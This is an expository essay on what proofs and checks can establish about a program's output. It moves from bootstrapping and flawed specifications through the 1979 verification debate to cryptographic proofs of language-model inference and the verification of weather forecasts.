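Suppose the engineer thinks it equally likely that P is always right and that P is wrong on one input in ten. P will agree with its own record in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds stay even after a million runs. If she instead checks 50 randomly chosen outputs against the definition, all 50 will pass if P is always right. If P is wrong on one input in ten, the probability that all 50 pass is 0.9^50, or about 0.005. Fifty passes would therefore raise the odds that P is always right to about 194 to 1.

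Titelbaum reaches a similar conclusion without probabilities, starting from the old idea that an investigation which can't undermine a claim can't support it either. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if

- the investigator has no justification for the claim beforehand;
- she knows that the investigation will not justify the opposite claim;
- she knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify it.

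Titelbaum argues that, apart from special cases such as memory loss, no correct theory of justification should allow someone to gain justification for a claim from an inquiry they know in advance can't count against it. In his main example, a king has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully to the court, or to invent convincing ones if he has had none. The king therefore knows in advance that nothing he hears will count against the rumour. Titelbaum says it would be absurd for the king to gain justification for believing the rumour by listening, even if every story is true.

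### Whether some self-support is harmless

Some philosophers answer that people cannot avoid some self-support. Someone who doubts their eyesight can test it only with their eyes or with another sense, which may need testing too. James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory that rules out bootstrapping will be open to scepticism, the view that we have little or no knowledge. He may think bootstrapping is worth accepting if avoiding scepticism requires it.

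Crispin Wright offered another solution, which is that people may accept the reliability of a few fundamental processes, such as perception, without evidence. They don't earn this entitlement through investigation, so they don't need to bootstrap. Titelbaum points out that Wright would not extend this entitlement to the fuel gauge. Roxanne would need evidence that the gauge is reliable before she could rely on it.

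Philosophers still disagree about when bootstrapping is acceptable. Markie (2005), in *Easy knowledge*, and McBride (2017), in *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, both defend the possibility of basic knowledge, which comes from a source that one doesn't yet know to be reliable. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) rejects a blanket ban on bootstrapping and proposes modest restrictions that would block the argument against reliabilism. Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, argues that recent attempts to defend bootstrapped knowledge fail. Barnett argues that nobody may rely on a questionable source about anything, its own reliability included. On his view, Roxanne goes wrong on the first day, when she concludes that the tank is full.

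Even the more permissive views would not help the supplier of P much. The person operating a verifier has to trust some things without checking them, such as their own reading of the screen, and Wright's entitlement might cover that. But a program written last month is more like a fuel gauge than like eyesight, because its output can be checked by other means. Roxanne could put a dipstick in the tank, and the engineer could check a greatest common divisor with a few multiplications and divisions.

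Reliabilism is also little help to someone deciding whether to accept an output. On this view, Roxanne gains justification if her gauge is in fact reliable. But a driver with a broken gauge could go through the same steps and feel equally confident. Someone judging P wants to know which position they are in, and they can't find out by comparing P with itself.

### Answers that a procedure settles

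For some questions, only a procedure determines the answer. The distinction Rawls (1999) draws between kinds of procedural justice in *A Theory of Justice* helps to identify these questions.

| Kind of procedure | Is there an independent criterion for the outcome? | Is the procedure sure to meet it? | Rawls's example | Example from computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | yes | yes | dividing a cake | a correct program for greatest common divisors |
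| Imperfect | yes | no | a criminal trial | a weather model |
| Pure | no | the question doesn't arise | gambling on fair terms | a hash value |

When people divide a cake, the standard is equal shares, and they can meet it by having the person who cuts take the last piece. A trial also has a standard independent of its procedure, since the court should convict the defendant only if he committed the crime. But a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. A series of fair bets has no independent standard, so any distribution of the winnings is fair if the players followed the rules.

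A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which people use to detect changes to the file. A toy version might add up the positions of a word's letters in the alphabet and keep the last digit. For CAT, the sum is 3 + 1 + 20 = 24, so the hash value is 4. Only the rule makes 4 the right answer, so proving that the rule gives 4 for CAT also proves that the answer is right.

The rule here is the published definition, and a program meant to follow it can still be wrong. If the program numbered the letters from 0, it would compute 2 + 0 + 19 = 21 for CAT and return a hash value of 1. A proof that this program ran would not make 1 the right value.

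Rules for a ledger work similarly. Suppose an account holds 10 coins and its owner orders a payment of 7, then a payment of 5. If the rule is to take orders as they arrive and refuse any that the balance can't cover, the first payment goes through and 3 coins remain. If the rule is to take the smallest order first, 5 remain. Once the ledger's users have agreed on a rule, the correct balance is whatever that rule produces, even if the owner thinks they chose a bad one.

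In a lottery, how the operator obtains the input matters too. Suppose a lottery has five tickets, numbered 0 to 4, and the winning number is the remainder when a random number s is divided by 5. If s = 17, ticket 2 wins, and anyone can confirm the calculation. But an operator who was free to pick s could have picked 18 to make ticket 3 win, and the proof of execution would have been equally valid. Rawls stresses that people must actually have carried out a fair procedure, not just reached an outcome that one could have produced. The draw of s is part of the lottery, so a proof that covers only the division leaves out the part most open to cheating.

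People can also judge the rule itself by an independent standard. Suppose s is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 7. Tickets 0, 1 and 2 each win for two values of s, while tickets 3 and 4 each win for only one. If the operator promised everyone an equal chance, the rule breaks that promise, even though no single winner is wrong. The operator could fix this by drawing s again whenever it is 5, 6 or 7.

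In these cases, a proof that the agreed rule was applied to a properly obtained input covers everything anyone could want to know about the output. If a supplier claims that a program belongs in this group, the customer should ask whether anyone could have a reason to call its output wrong. A program that computes greatest common divisors does not belong, because anyone who can divide might have such a reason.

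### Specifications that allow wrong answers

A standard can be independent of the program and still be the wrong one. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. An empty list has no elements out of order, so a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification on every input.

The specification might also require the output to contain the same values as the input. For the input (3, 1, 3), this rules out the empty list but allows (1, 3), which is missing one of the 3s. The specification should instead require each value to appear as many times in the output as in the input.

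| Output for (3, 1, 3) | In order | Same values | Same values, same number of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty list | yes | no | no |
| (1, 3) | yes | yes | no |
| (1, 3, 3) | yes | yes | yes |
| (3, 1, 3) | no | yes | yes |

Only (1, 3, 3) is in order and has every value the right number of times.

In the extreme case, a specification is logically equivalent to TRUE, so every program meets it and the proof takes one step (Ladkin, 2019, in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list).

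A specification can also be too strict. If each element has to be larger than the one before it, no arrangement of (3, 1, 3) is correct. A specification that works for sorting numbers may also be incomplete for sorting records. If two customers are called Smith, a list sorted by surname may put either first. Anyone who wants the longer-standing customer first has to add that requirement.

A sentence or two is enough to specify sorting. De Millo and colleagues give an extreme example of real software, the payroll of the French national railway, with more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for downhill. They add that the specification of an operating system fills volumes and that nobody believes it is complete.

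### The dispute of 1979

McCarthy (1989) recounts in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that Turing and von Neumann each showed how to prove a small program correct, using a method that Floyd introduced in general form in 1967. By the late 1970s many computer scientists hoped to do the same for large programs. De Millo and colleagues argued that such proofs could not give people the confidence that proofs give mathematicians.

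Their main argument was that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after others have read its proof, restated it, generalised it and used it, finding errors along the way. Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. But a proof about a program may run to thousands of tedious lines that nobody will read, so it never gets this scrutiny.

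They also pointed out that a customer's requirements are informal while a program is formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal. They rejected the idea that success with small programs, such as those for greatest common divisors, would lead to proofs about large ones. An algorithm's specification may stay the same for centuries, whereas a billing system's may change daily.

The journal printed eleven letters in reply as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, agreed with the article for practical reasons. In his experience the expensive errors were in specifications, and neither testing nor proof could find these because the program did what its specification required. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48 percent of their staff hours on maintenance and enhancement.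 Of that time, 17 percent went on emergency fixes and routine debugging and 40 percent on enhancements for users. The survey supports Hill only in part, since users may ask for enhancements because their needs have changed, not because anyone misunderstood them at the start.

Joshua Turner objected that a computer can't use a specification until somebody encodes it, and that the encoding is itself a program that may contain mistakes. An automatic verifier would therefore show only that two encodings agree. De Millo and colleagues added in their response that if specifications were less prone to error than programs, there would be no reason to write the program. Speed may be one reason. The definition of a greatest common divisor is easier to get right than Euclid's algorithm, but a computer that applied the definition directly, by trying every possible divisor, would take far too long on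 large numbers.

Leslie Lamport defended verification. He compared a program that nobody has shown to be correct to a mathematical conjecture, and argued that the journal should require authors to convince readers that their published programs were correct. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, he credits De Millo and colleagues with excellent observations but says they framed the debate as a choice between ignoring verification and taking an unrealistic view of it. He concedes that quite a few people held that view.

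In a letter in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, W. D. Maurer, who believed in verification but accepted that part of the work is informal, distinguished program correctness from specification correctness. A program is correct if it satisfies its specification, and a specification is correct if it describes what the users wanted. Maurer wrote that only program correctness can be proved, because "we have no way of proving what users want". His example was a program that could be proved correct and still send someone a check for $0.00, because the specification didn't rule that out.

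By this point the two sides agreed that a proof cannot show that a specification expresses what people want, but they still disagreed about whether the provable part was worth the effort. De Millo and colleagues replied that they knew of no objective evidence that verification worked as well as ordinary testing. They had also predicted that an automatic verifier would never report "VERIFIED" for a real-life program. Bartsch and Goerigk's proved checker for railway plans is some evidence against that prediction, though the program was small.

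### Programs as physical things

The philosopher James Fetzer reopened the argument nine years later on different grounds. *Program Verification* (Fetzer, 1988) distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which Fetzer regards as causal models of those structures. Logic can establish facts about an algorithm, but what happens when a machine runs a program depends on physical causes, which people can learn about only from experience. Fetzer concludes that no method of proof can guarantee a program's performance with complete reliability, even in theory.

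In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter with ten signatures, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They objected that verification researchers did not claim to give an absolute guarantee about what happens on physical hardware, and that Fetzer had overlooked work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer answered that he had found claims of such a guarantee in publications by Hoare and Dijkstra. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, from the inconclusive relative verification that does. He also suggested that his critics accompany cruise missiles that reprogram themselves in flight, to show how they would verify those programs. The journal's editor, Peter Denning, defended the decision to publish on the grounds that four computer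 scientists had reviewed the article and it had gone through four rounds of revision.

Ladkin thinks a specification equivalent to TRUE refutes Fetzer, because anyone can verify a real program running on real hardware against it. This does show that Fetzer's claim is too strong as Ladkin summarises it, "program verification is impossible". But Fetzer denied that verification can guarantee how a program will perform, and a proof against this specification guarantees nothing about performance.

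Fetzer is right that proving an algorithm correct doesn't prove that a chip will execute it correctly, as the Pentium's faulty division table shows. A verifier who checks each output, as one can for greatest common divisors, doesn't have to trust the prover's chip. The verifier's own machine is physical too, but it only has to perform a few operations correctly.

### Questions to ask about a proposed standard

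Suppose that a firm orders a program to send refund checks to its customers, and the supplier proposes a specification. Before accepting any proof based on it, the firm could ask:

1. **Which outputs would it rule out?** If the specification says that each check must be for the amount the system calculates, no error in the calculation could ever violate it.
2. **Where did it come from?** A table of correct refunds is of little use if the supplier produced it with the program. Someone could work out a few refunds by hand from the firm's contracts, without first seeing the program's answers.
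3. **What is the laziest program that would satisfy it?** "No customer receives more than we owe them" sounds sensible, but a program that never sends a check would comply.
4. **Does every input have an acceptable output?** If each refund must go out within a day and needs a manager's approval, there may be no way to handle a request that arrives when the managers are away.
5. **Have the people who will live with the results seen examples?** An accountant who reads through a sample of proposed checks may notice one for $0.00 that nobody thought to forbid.
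6. **If only a rule determines the answer, who chose the rule and who supplies the inputs?** The firm might give a bonus to one customer drawn by lot. The specification would then have to cover how the program gets its random number, as well as what it does with it.

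## How to prove that a given program was run

A customer who trusts a program, or who needs to know that a supplier used it, will want evidence for the execution claim, y = P(x). The evidence can come from running the program again, from a second supplier, from a special chip or from a cryptographic proof. All of these follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Fix the program, the input and the arithmetic.
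2. Commit to any data that is too large to send each time.
3. Run the program.
4. Produce evidence of the run.
5. Check the evidence.

The parties have to agree on exactly how the arithmetic is done because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Two machines can therefore both run the program faithfully and get different results because they added in a different order.

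This causes trouble with neural networks, which pass their input through many layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function. Solberg (2026) notes that the results of ordinary neural-network software change with the order of additions and with the number of requests it handles together. *Sable*, Solberg's system for proving what a language model produced, therefore uses only whole numbers, with a fixed rule for every rounding.

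A commitment is a short fingerprint of a large file. The prover can make one by hashing the file's entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. Cryptographers call this a Merkle tree. Once the prover has published the last hash, it can't change an entry undetected unless it finds two inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for a good hash function. To reveal one entry out of 1,048,576, the prover sends it with 20 hashes, and the verifier uses them to recompute the last hash and check that it matches the published one.

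### What each method asks the verifier to trust

| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | its own computer | the verifier repeats the whole run |
| Two servers and a referee | at least one of the servers | a second server repeats the run |
| Attestation by hardware | the chip's maker and its design | very little |
| Cryptographic proof | the assumptions behind the cryptography | the prover does many times the original work |

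Re-execution requires a computer that can handle the whole job. A verifier can save work by repeating only a sample of the runs, but *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* points out that this assumes wrong answers are fairly common. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, checking 100 answers gives less than a 10 percent chance of finding an error.

The verifier could also send the same job to two suppliers and compare their answers. Agreement is weak evidence if both use the same hardware and software. If they disagree, a referee can find out which one is wrong without repeating the run. This method is called refereed delegation.

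Suppose the run has 1,048,576 steps, and each server commits to a fingerprint of its memory after every step. The servers agree about the start and disagree about the end. The referee asks both for their fingerprints at the halfway point. If the fingerprints match, the referee searches the second half for the disagreement, and otherwise it searches the first half. After 20 questions, it has found a single step that both servers began in the same state and finished in different states. The referee carries out that step and rejects the server that got it wrong.

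*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for neural networks in which the number of rounds grows only as the logarithm of the network's size. The method works if at least one server is honest. If both servers return the same wrong answer, the referee has no disagreement to investigate.

Attestation relies on a chip with a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. The chip hashes the program it loads, runs it in the protected area and signs a statement that includes the hash and the output. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes attestation as fast, but notes that the verifier must trust both the manufacturer and the protected area's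 software. Anyone who extracted a key from a chip could sign a false statement about any program.

A cryptographic proof doesn't need a special chip or a second supplier, and anyone can check it later. The verifier must assume, for example, that it is hard to find two files with the same hash. It must also trust its own checking program, as it does when checking a greatest common divisor.

### Turning a run into equations

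To make a cryptographic proof, the prover and verifier first translate the program into equations that hold only if every step is right. The faulty version of Euclid's algorithm, which returns the first remainder below 10, shows how. On the input (46, 39), its first division must satisfy

46 = q × 39 + r,

with r between 0 and 38. The choice of whether to stop also becomes arithmetic. Let s be 1 if r is below 10 and 0 otherwise. The equation s(s − 1) = 0 allows only those two values, and further equations make s depend on r in the right way. The output is then

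y = s × r + (1 − s) × t,

where t is the result of continuing with the divisions. A loop becomes many copies of the same equations, enough for the longest run the parties allow.

The transcript for this input includes q = 1, r = 7, s = 1 and y = 7. The greatest common divisor is 1, but no transcript with y = 1 satisfies the equations, because they describe the faulty program.

Checking every equation would take about as long as running the program, while checking a few at random could easily miss one false equation among millions. The solution is to combine the equations so that an error in one of them shows up almost everywhere. Suppose there are four equations, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let e₀₀ be the left side of the first minus its right side, and define the other errors in the same way. Now let

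E(a, b) = (1 − a)(1 − b)e₀₀ + (1 − a)b e₀₁ + a(1 − b)e₁₀ + ab e₁₁.

Setting a and b to 0 or 1 picks out a single error, but they can take other values. To keep the numbers small, all the arithmetic is modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. So a and b can each take 97 values.

If every equation holds, E is 0 everywhere. If only the last equation is wrong, by 3, then E(a, b) = 3ab, which is 0 only when a or b is 0, as in 193 of the 9,409 possible pairs. A verifier who learned E at one random pair would therefore find the error about 98 percent of the time, while a verifier who checked one random equation would find it 25 percent of the time.

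However, E(a, b) is a sum with one term for every equation. With millions of equations, the verifier can't afford to add it up.

### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol lets a prover convince a verifier that such a sum has a particular total. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised it, and Shamir built on it to prove that IP = PSPACE. The example here again uses arithmetic modulo 97, with the function

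g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₁x₂.

The prover claims that the values of g sum to 4 over the four inputs where x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. The claim is true because the values are 0, 0, 1 and 3.

In round one, the prover replaces x₁ with a variable X and adds up over the two values of x₂:

g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 3X = 4X.

The prover sends 4X. The verifier sets X to 0 and to 1, and checks that the results, 0 and 4, add up to the claimed total. It then picks a random number from 0 to 96, called a challenge. If it picks 5, the prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 20, since 4 × 5 = 20.

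In round two, the prover sends g(5, X) = 5 + 10X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 15, which add up to 20 as required. The verifier picks a second challenge, 7, and substitutes it into the prover's polynomial to get 5 + 70 = 75. It then computes g(5, 7) itself, gets 5 + 2 × 5 × 7 = 75, and accepts because the two values match.

Suppose instead that the prover claims a total of 6. It can't send 4X, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 4. It might send 6X, which passes that check but agrees with 4X only at X = 0. With the challenge 5, the prover must now defend a total of 30 when the true total is 20. It could send 5 + 20X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 30. With the challenge 7, the value of this polynomial is 145, or 48 modulo 97. The verifier calculates g(5, 7) = 75 and rejects the claim.

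This prover succeeds only if one of the challenges happens to be 0. In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree in at most d places, so each round gives a cheating prover at most d chances to escape. For n variables and a number system with |F| elements, the soundness error is at most

nd/|F|.

Here n = 2, d = 1 and |F| = 97, which gives 2/97, or about 2 percent.

The verifier saved no work in this example, since it could have added the four numbers more quickly. With 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion terms, but the protocol needs only 30 rounds and one evaluation of g. But the number system must be much larger, because if g has degree 3 in each variable, the bound modulo 97 is 90/97, which is useless.

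Real systems therefore use very large fields. A field is a number system in which you can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except 0. Solberg's system does much of its arithmetic modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, which suits ordinary processors, but it takes its sum-check challenges from a field with about 2^124 elements. This lowers the bound for the 30-variable sum to about 4 in 10^36.

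### From one sum to a whole network

The verifier could work out g(5, 7) because g has a short formula. In a neural network, the corresponding function depends on millions of weights and intermediate values. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, in which every entry of the product is a sum. If C is the product of A and B, the prover can use sum-check to show that

C(r, s) = the sum over k of A(r, k) × B(k, s).

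Here r and s are random points, and the polynomials A, B and C extend the three matrices just as E extended the list of errors. If A has 4,096 columns, this takes 12 rounds.

At the end of the sum-check, the verifier needs the values of A and B at random points. If B contains the network's weights, the prover supplies its value with evidence that it matches the commitment to the weights. If A is the output of the previous layer, its value becomes the claim for another sum-check. The verifier works back through the layers in this way until it reaches the input, which it already knows.

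Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum devised this layer-by-layer method, called GKR after their initials. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) applies it to transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. When two later calculations use the same layer's output, the verifier combines the two resulting claims with a random weight, so the prover has to prove only one.

Some functions in a network, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as polynomials. The parties instead publish a table of permitted input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears in the table.

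A prover can also prove each layer separately. *NanoZK* (2026) does this and connects the proofs with hashes of the values passed between layers. Several machines can then work on different proofs at once. Each proof is about 6.9 kB for networks up to 768 values wide.

### Short proofs without a conversation

Sum-check needs a verifier present to choose the challenges. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir's technique removes this need by taking each challenge from a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. In the example, the prover would hash its claim together with the polynomial 4X, then use the result modulo 97 as the first challenge. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the proof without interacting with the prover.

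As in Freivalds' test, the prover must commit to each polynomial before it learns the challenge. If it knew in advance that the first challenge would be 5, it could claim a total of 6 and send 55 + 90X. The values at 0 and 1 add up to 200, which is 6 modulo 97, so the polynomial passes the first check. Its value at 5 is 505, which is 20 modulo 97. Since 20 is the true value, the prover could follow the rules after that and the verifier would accept the false total.

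Hashing also lets a dishonest prover privately try different false polynomials until one produces a convenient challenge. Modulo 97, this would take about a hundred attempts. Solberg bounds a forger's chance of success by multiplying the interactive proof's error, 2^−103, by the number of hashes the forger can compute. Even 2^60 attempts would succeed with probability at most 2^−43, or about one in 9 trillion.

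Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a SNARK, for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Argument" means that the guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power. If a proof is still too long, the prover can write a second, shorter proof that a verifier would accept the first. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses this method to produce proofs of constant size.

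A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the claim is true, which allows a company to keep its weights secret. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights. The system is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

### What it costs to prove a network's output

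Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose proving system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. It also repeats an estimate that zkLLM, a 2024 system built for language models, would need 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens and another 23 days for the commitments.

That estimate is too pessimistic for current methods because it assumes the prover starts again for every token. According to Solberg, zkLLM commits to a model only once. A prover can also prove a finished text's computation in a single pass, since each token depends only on the ones before it.

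Papers from 2026 report these costs:

| Model | Work proved | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, using zkLLM | one inference | 388.3 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s | Anchuri and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s | Solberg |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | Solberg |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 tokens | 121.8 s | 165.1 MiB | 26.5 s | Solberg |
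| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s | Solberg |

An inference is one run of a trained network. The Qwen models in the table have at least about 30 billion weights, but Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about a tenth of its weights for each token. Solberg used one graphics processor with 96 GB of memory and committed to the weights beforehand. The prompt supplied all but the last 16 tokens, which the model generated. Proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B took 50 times as long as computing them and cost about 6.4 cents at public rental prices. Anchuri and colleagues timed zkLLM on an older, smaller graphics processor and took the proof size from the original zkLLM paper, so readers can't use the table to rank the two systems.

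Ordinary processors can produce proofs for smaller models. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proves an inference of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, in 21.8 seconds. Xia and colleagues list a newer system, DeepProve, as proving up to 174 tokens per minute for the same model.

Some of the most striking figures need more caution. Solberg reports that Anthropic's FlashProve handles a model with 400.7 billion weights, taking 223 seconds for 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens each, with proofs of about 18.8 MB. By default, though, each proof checks only one token of the reply. Xia and colleagues also list a claim of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights, but it comes from a company blog post that hasn't been peer-reviewed. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes systems like DeepProve as early-stage infrastructure that can't yet replace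 ordinary high-volume services.

### Faster checks with a weaker guarantee

Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of the prover's work by checking only a sample of the computation. The server commits to the value of every neuron (a single unit in a layer). The client picks a random neuron in the last layer and checks that its value follows from the weights and the neurons that feed into it. The client then picks one of those neurons at random, checks it the same way, and repeats this layer by layer back to the input.

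For Llama-2-7B, the server took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the values, compared with 388.3 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same machine. The client took 12.44 milliseconds to check about 3.4 MB of evidence.

Anchuri and colleagues tested whether the check would detect a substituted model by comparing pairs of similar networks. One pair was two ResNet-18 image classifiers, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. The other pair was the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B. The networks in each pair gave measurably different values along every path tested, including 176,100 paths for the classifiers. Both classifiers were good at recognising dogs, so a server that swapped them would often have given the right answer, but the check would still have exposed the swap because it tests whether the specified model was run.

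These experiments support what Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness, which means that the client can detect a server that runs a substantially different model and commits to the values that model produced. A server that makes up values is harder to catch. If it falsifies one neuron's value in a layer of 4,096 (the width of Llama-2-7B's main layers), a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that neuron. The client would need about 2,840 independent paths for a 50% chance of catching the server.

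Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge values for the chat model, and the check detected the forgery on every one of about 3.5 million paths. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist and leave a guarantee against every possible forgery as an open problem for language models. They argue that a weaker check can still deter a company from routinely substituting a cheaper model, since many of its requests would be checked and it might pay a heavy penalty if caught.

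### What an execution proof can detect

Qu and colleagues point out that a provider can cut costs by secretly using a smaller model. *VeriLLM* (2025) lists changes that are harder to notice, such as storing numbers less precisely, removing some of the weights or rewriting the customer's prompt. A full cryptographic proof exposes changed weights because they don't match the published commitment. It can also stop a company from showing an auditor an unbiased model while using a biased one on the public, as long as every decision comes with a proof tied to the model the auditor examined.

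A server that skips a layer to save time can't satisfy the equations for that layer. If it runs the whole model and then alters the result, the equation that connects the last layer to the output doesn't hold.

Cutting an answer short is harder to detect, because the model did produce every token that remains. Solberg therefore makes the stopping rule part of the claim, so the answer must end with a token that signals the end or reach an agreed maximum length. Language models often choose at random among likely tokens, so Solberg's system derives the random numbers partly from a number the customer supplies. This prevents the server from picking numbers that favour a particular answer, although it can still refuse to reply.

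### What an accepted proof leaves open

A bug in the program survives the proof, as with the faulty program's answer of 7 for (46, 39).

The input may also be false. A proof that a bank's program approved a loan for someone earning $90,000 remains valid even if the applicant earns only $50,000. With language models, the provider may add hidden instructions before the customer's prompt. Solberg requires the customer to see the complete input and convert it into tokens independently. The customer also needs a trustworthy source for the commitment to the weights, because a server that supplied the commitment itself could commit to the wrong model. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment.

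Someone may have mistranslated the program into equations. The division step in the faulty program required 46 = q × 39 + r, but the equation only had to hold modulo 97. A dishonest prover could therefore choose q = 6 and r = 6, because 6 × 39 + 6 = 240, which leaves a remainder of 46 when divided by 97. This r is within the permitted range, so the prover could pass the check while falsely claiming that the program returned 6. Adding the equation q(q − 1) = 0 prevents this by limiting q to 0 or 1.

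Solberg's system needs similar limits throughout, since the sums inside a language model can come close to the prime the system uses. Its tests include forgeries that exploit missing limits. Such tests can find mistakes but can't show that none remain. According to Solberg, Anthropic used a program that checks mathematical proofs to verify FlashProve's protocol, but only tested the software that carries it out.

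Finally, the proved program may round differently from the original. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B and the usual version agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard collection of Wikipedia text. The effect on test scores was smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the whole-number version answered 81.8 percent of questions correctly, against 83.2 percent for the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were 88.0 and 88.6 percent. A customer who receives a valid proof therefore knows what the whole-number version produced, but the original might have given a different reply.

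## What can and cannot be checked about a long-range weather forecast

A company that sells weather forecasts could use a proof of execution to show which program it ran. Suppose that on 1 June it announces that rain will fall in Oslo on 1 July, 30 days later. Its customers have three separate claims to consider:

1. The company ran the model it named on the data it named, and the output was rain in Oslo on 1 July.
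2. The computer solved the model's equations accurately.
3. Rain will fall in Oslo on 1 July.

A long-range weather forecast can involve three claims. The first is an execution claim, that the computer ran the stated program. The other two are correctness claims, that the output is close to the exact solution of the equations and that the forecast matches the weather. An accurate solution can still give a wrong forecast if the equations describe the atmosphere badly.

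A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each one. The starting values come from observations. The program uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate what the values will be a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast date. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), used a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with more than 900 million grid points and time steps of 450 seconds. A 30-day run would take 5,760 steps.

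| Claim | Evidence on 1 June | Evidence on 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| The named model gave this output | a repeat run or a proof of execution | the same |
| The computer solved the equations accurately | tests on problems with known solutions, and runs with smaller steps | the same |
| Rain will fall in Oslo on 1 July | the record of earlier forecasts | a rain gauge in Oslo |

Agreeing on the rounding matters especially for the first claim, because a difference in the last digit on 1 June can produce a different forecast for 1 July.

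### Whether the computer solved the equations

Suppose a mass of air is 16 degrees warmer than its surroundings, and the difference T obeys the equation

dT/dt = −T,

where t is the time in days. The exact difference after one day is 16/e, or about 5.89 degrees. A program that takes half-day steps removes half of the difference at each step, so it goes from 16 to 8 to 4. Shorter steps give better answers:

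| Length of step | Computed difference after one day | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 day | 4.00 | 1.89 |
| 1/4 day | 5.06 | 0.82 |
| 1/8 day | 5.50 | 0.39 |

Halving the step roughly halves the error. If it didn't, the programmer would suspect a bug. Nobody has an exact solution for a real weather forecast, but modellers can compare runs with each other. Here the computed difference changes by 1.06 degrees after the first halving and by 0.44 after the second, which suggests the answers are converging. Modellers can also check that the program conserves quantities such as mass.

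Rerunning a forecast with shorter time steps or smaller grid boxes gives weaker evidence that the equations were solved correctly as the forecast gets longer. These changes alter small details of the computed weather, and the differences grow. By day 30, two careful solutions of the same equations may show different weather over Oslo.

Some newer models don't solve such equations. GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, learned from past weather records to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, using the atmosphere's current state and its state six hours earlier. It makes longer forecasts by taking its own output as input. For a model like this, only the first and third claims apply.

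### Verification, validation and open systems

Modellers usually use "verification" to mean finding mistakes in the program and estimating the error in a particular solution. Validation means testing whether the model represents the real system well enough for its purpose. *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (Babuška and Oden, 2006) argues that modellers can carry out verification with a high degree of confidence and that validation is the major bottleneck.

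Weather forecasters use "verification" differently. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) uses it to mean comparing forecasts with the weather that followed, which tests the third claim.

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, object to the way modellers use "verification" and "validation". They argue that verifying a statement means establishing its truth, which is possible only in a closed system such as mathematics. Their example is a writer who says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay home and revise a paper. It rains, but a visitor finds that she isn't home, because her mother has died. She meant what she said, but her statement didn't allow for every circumstance.

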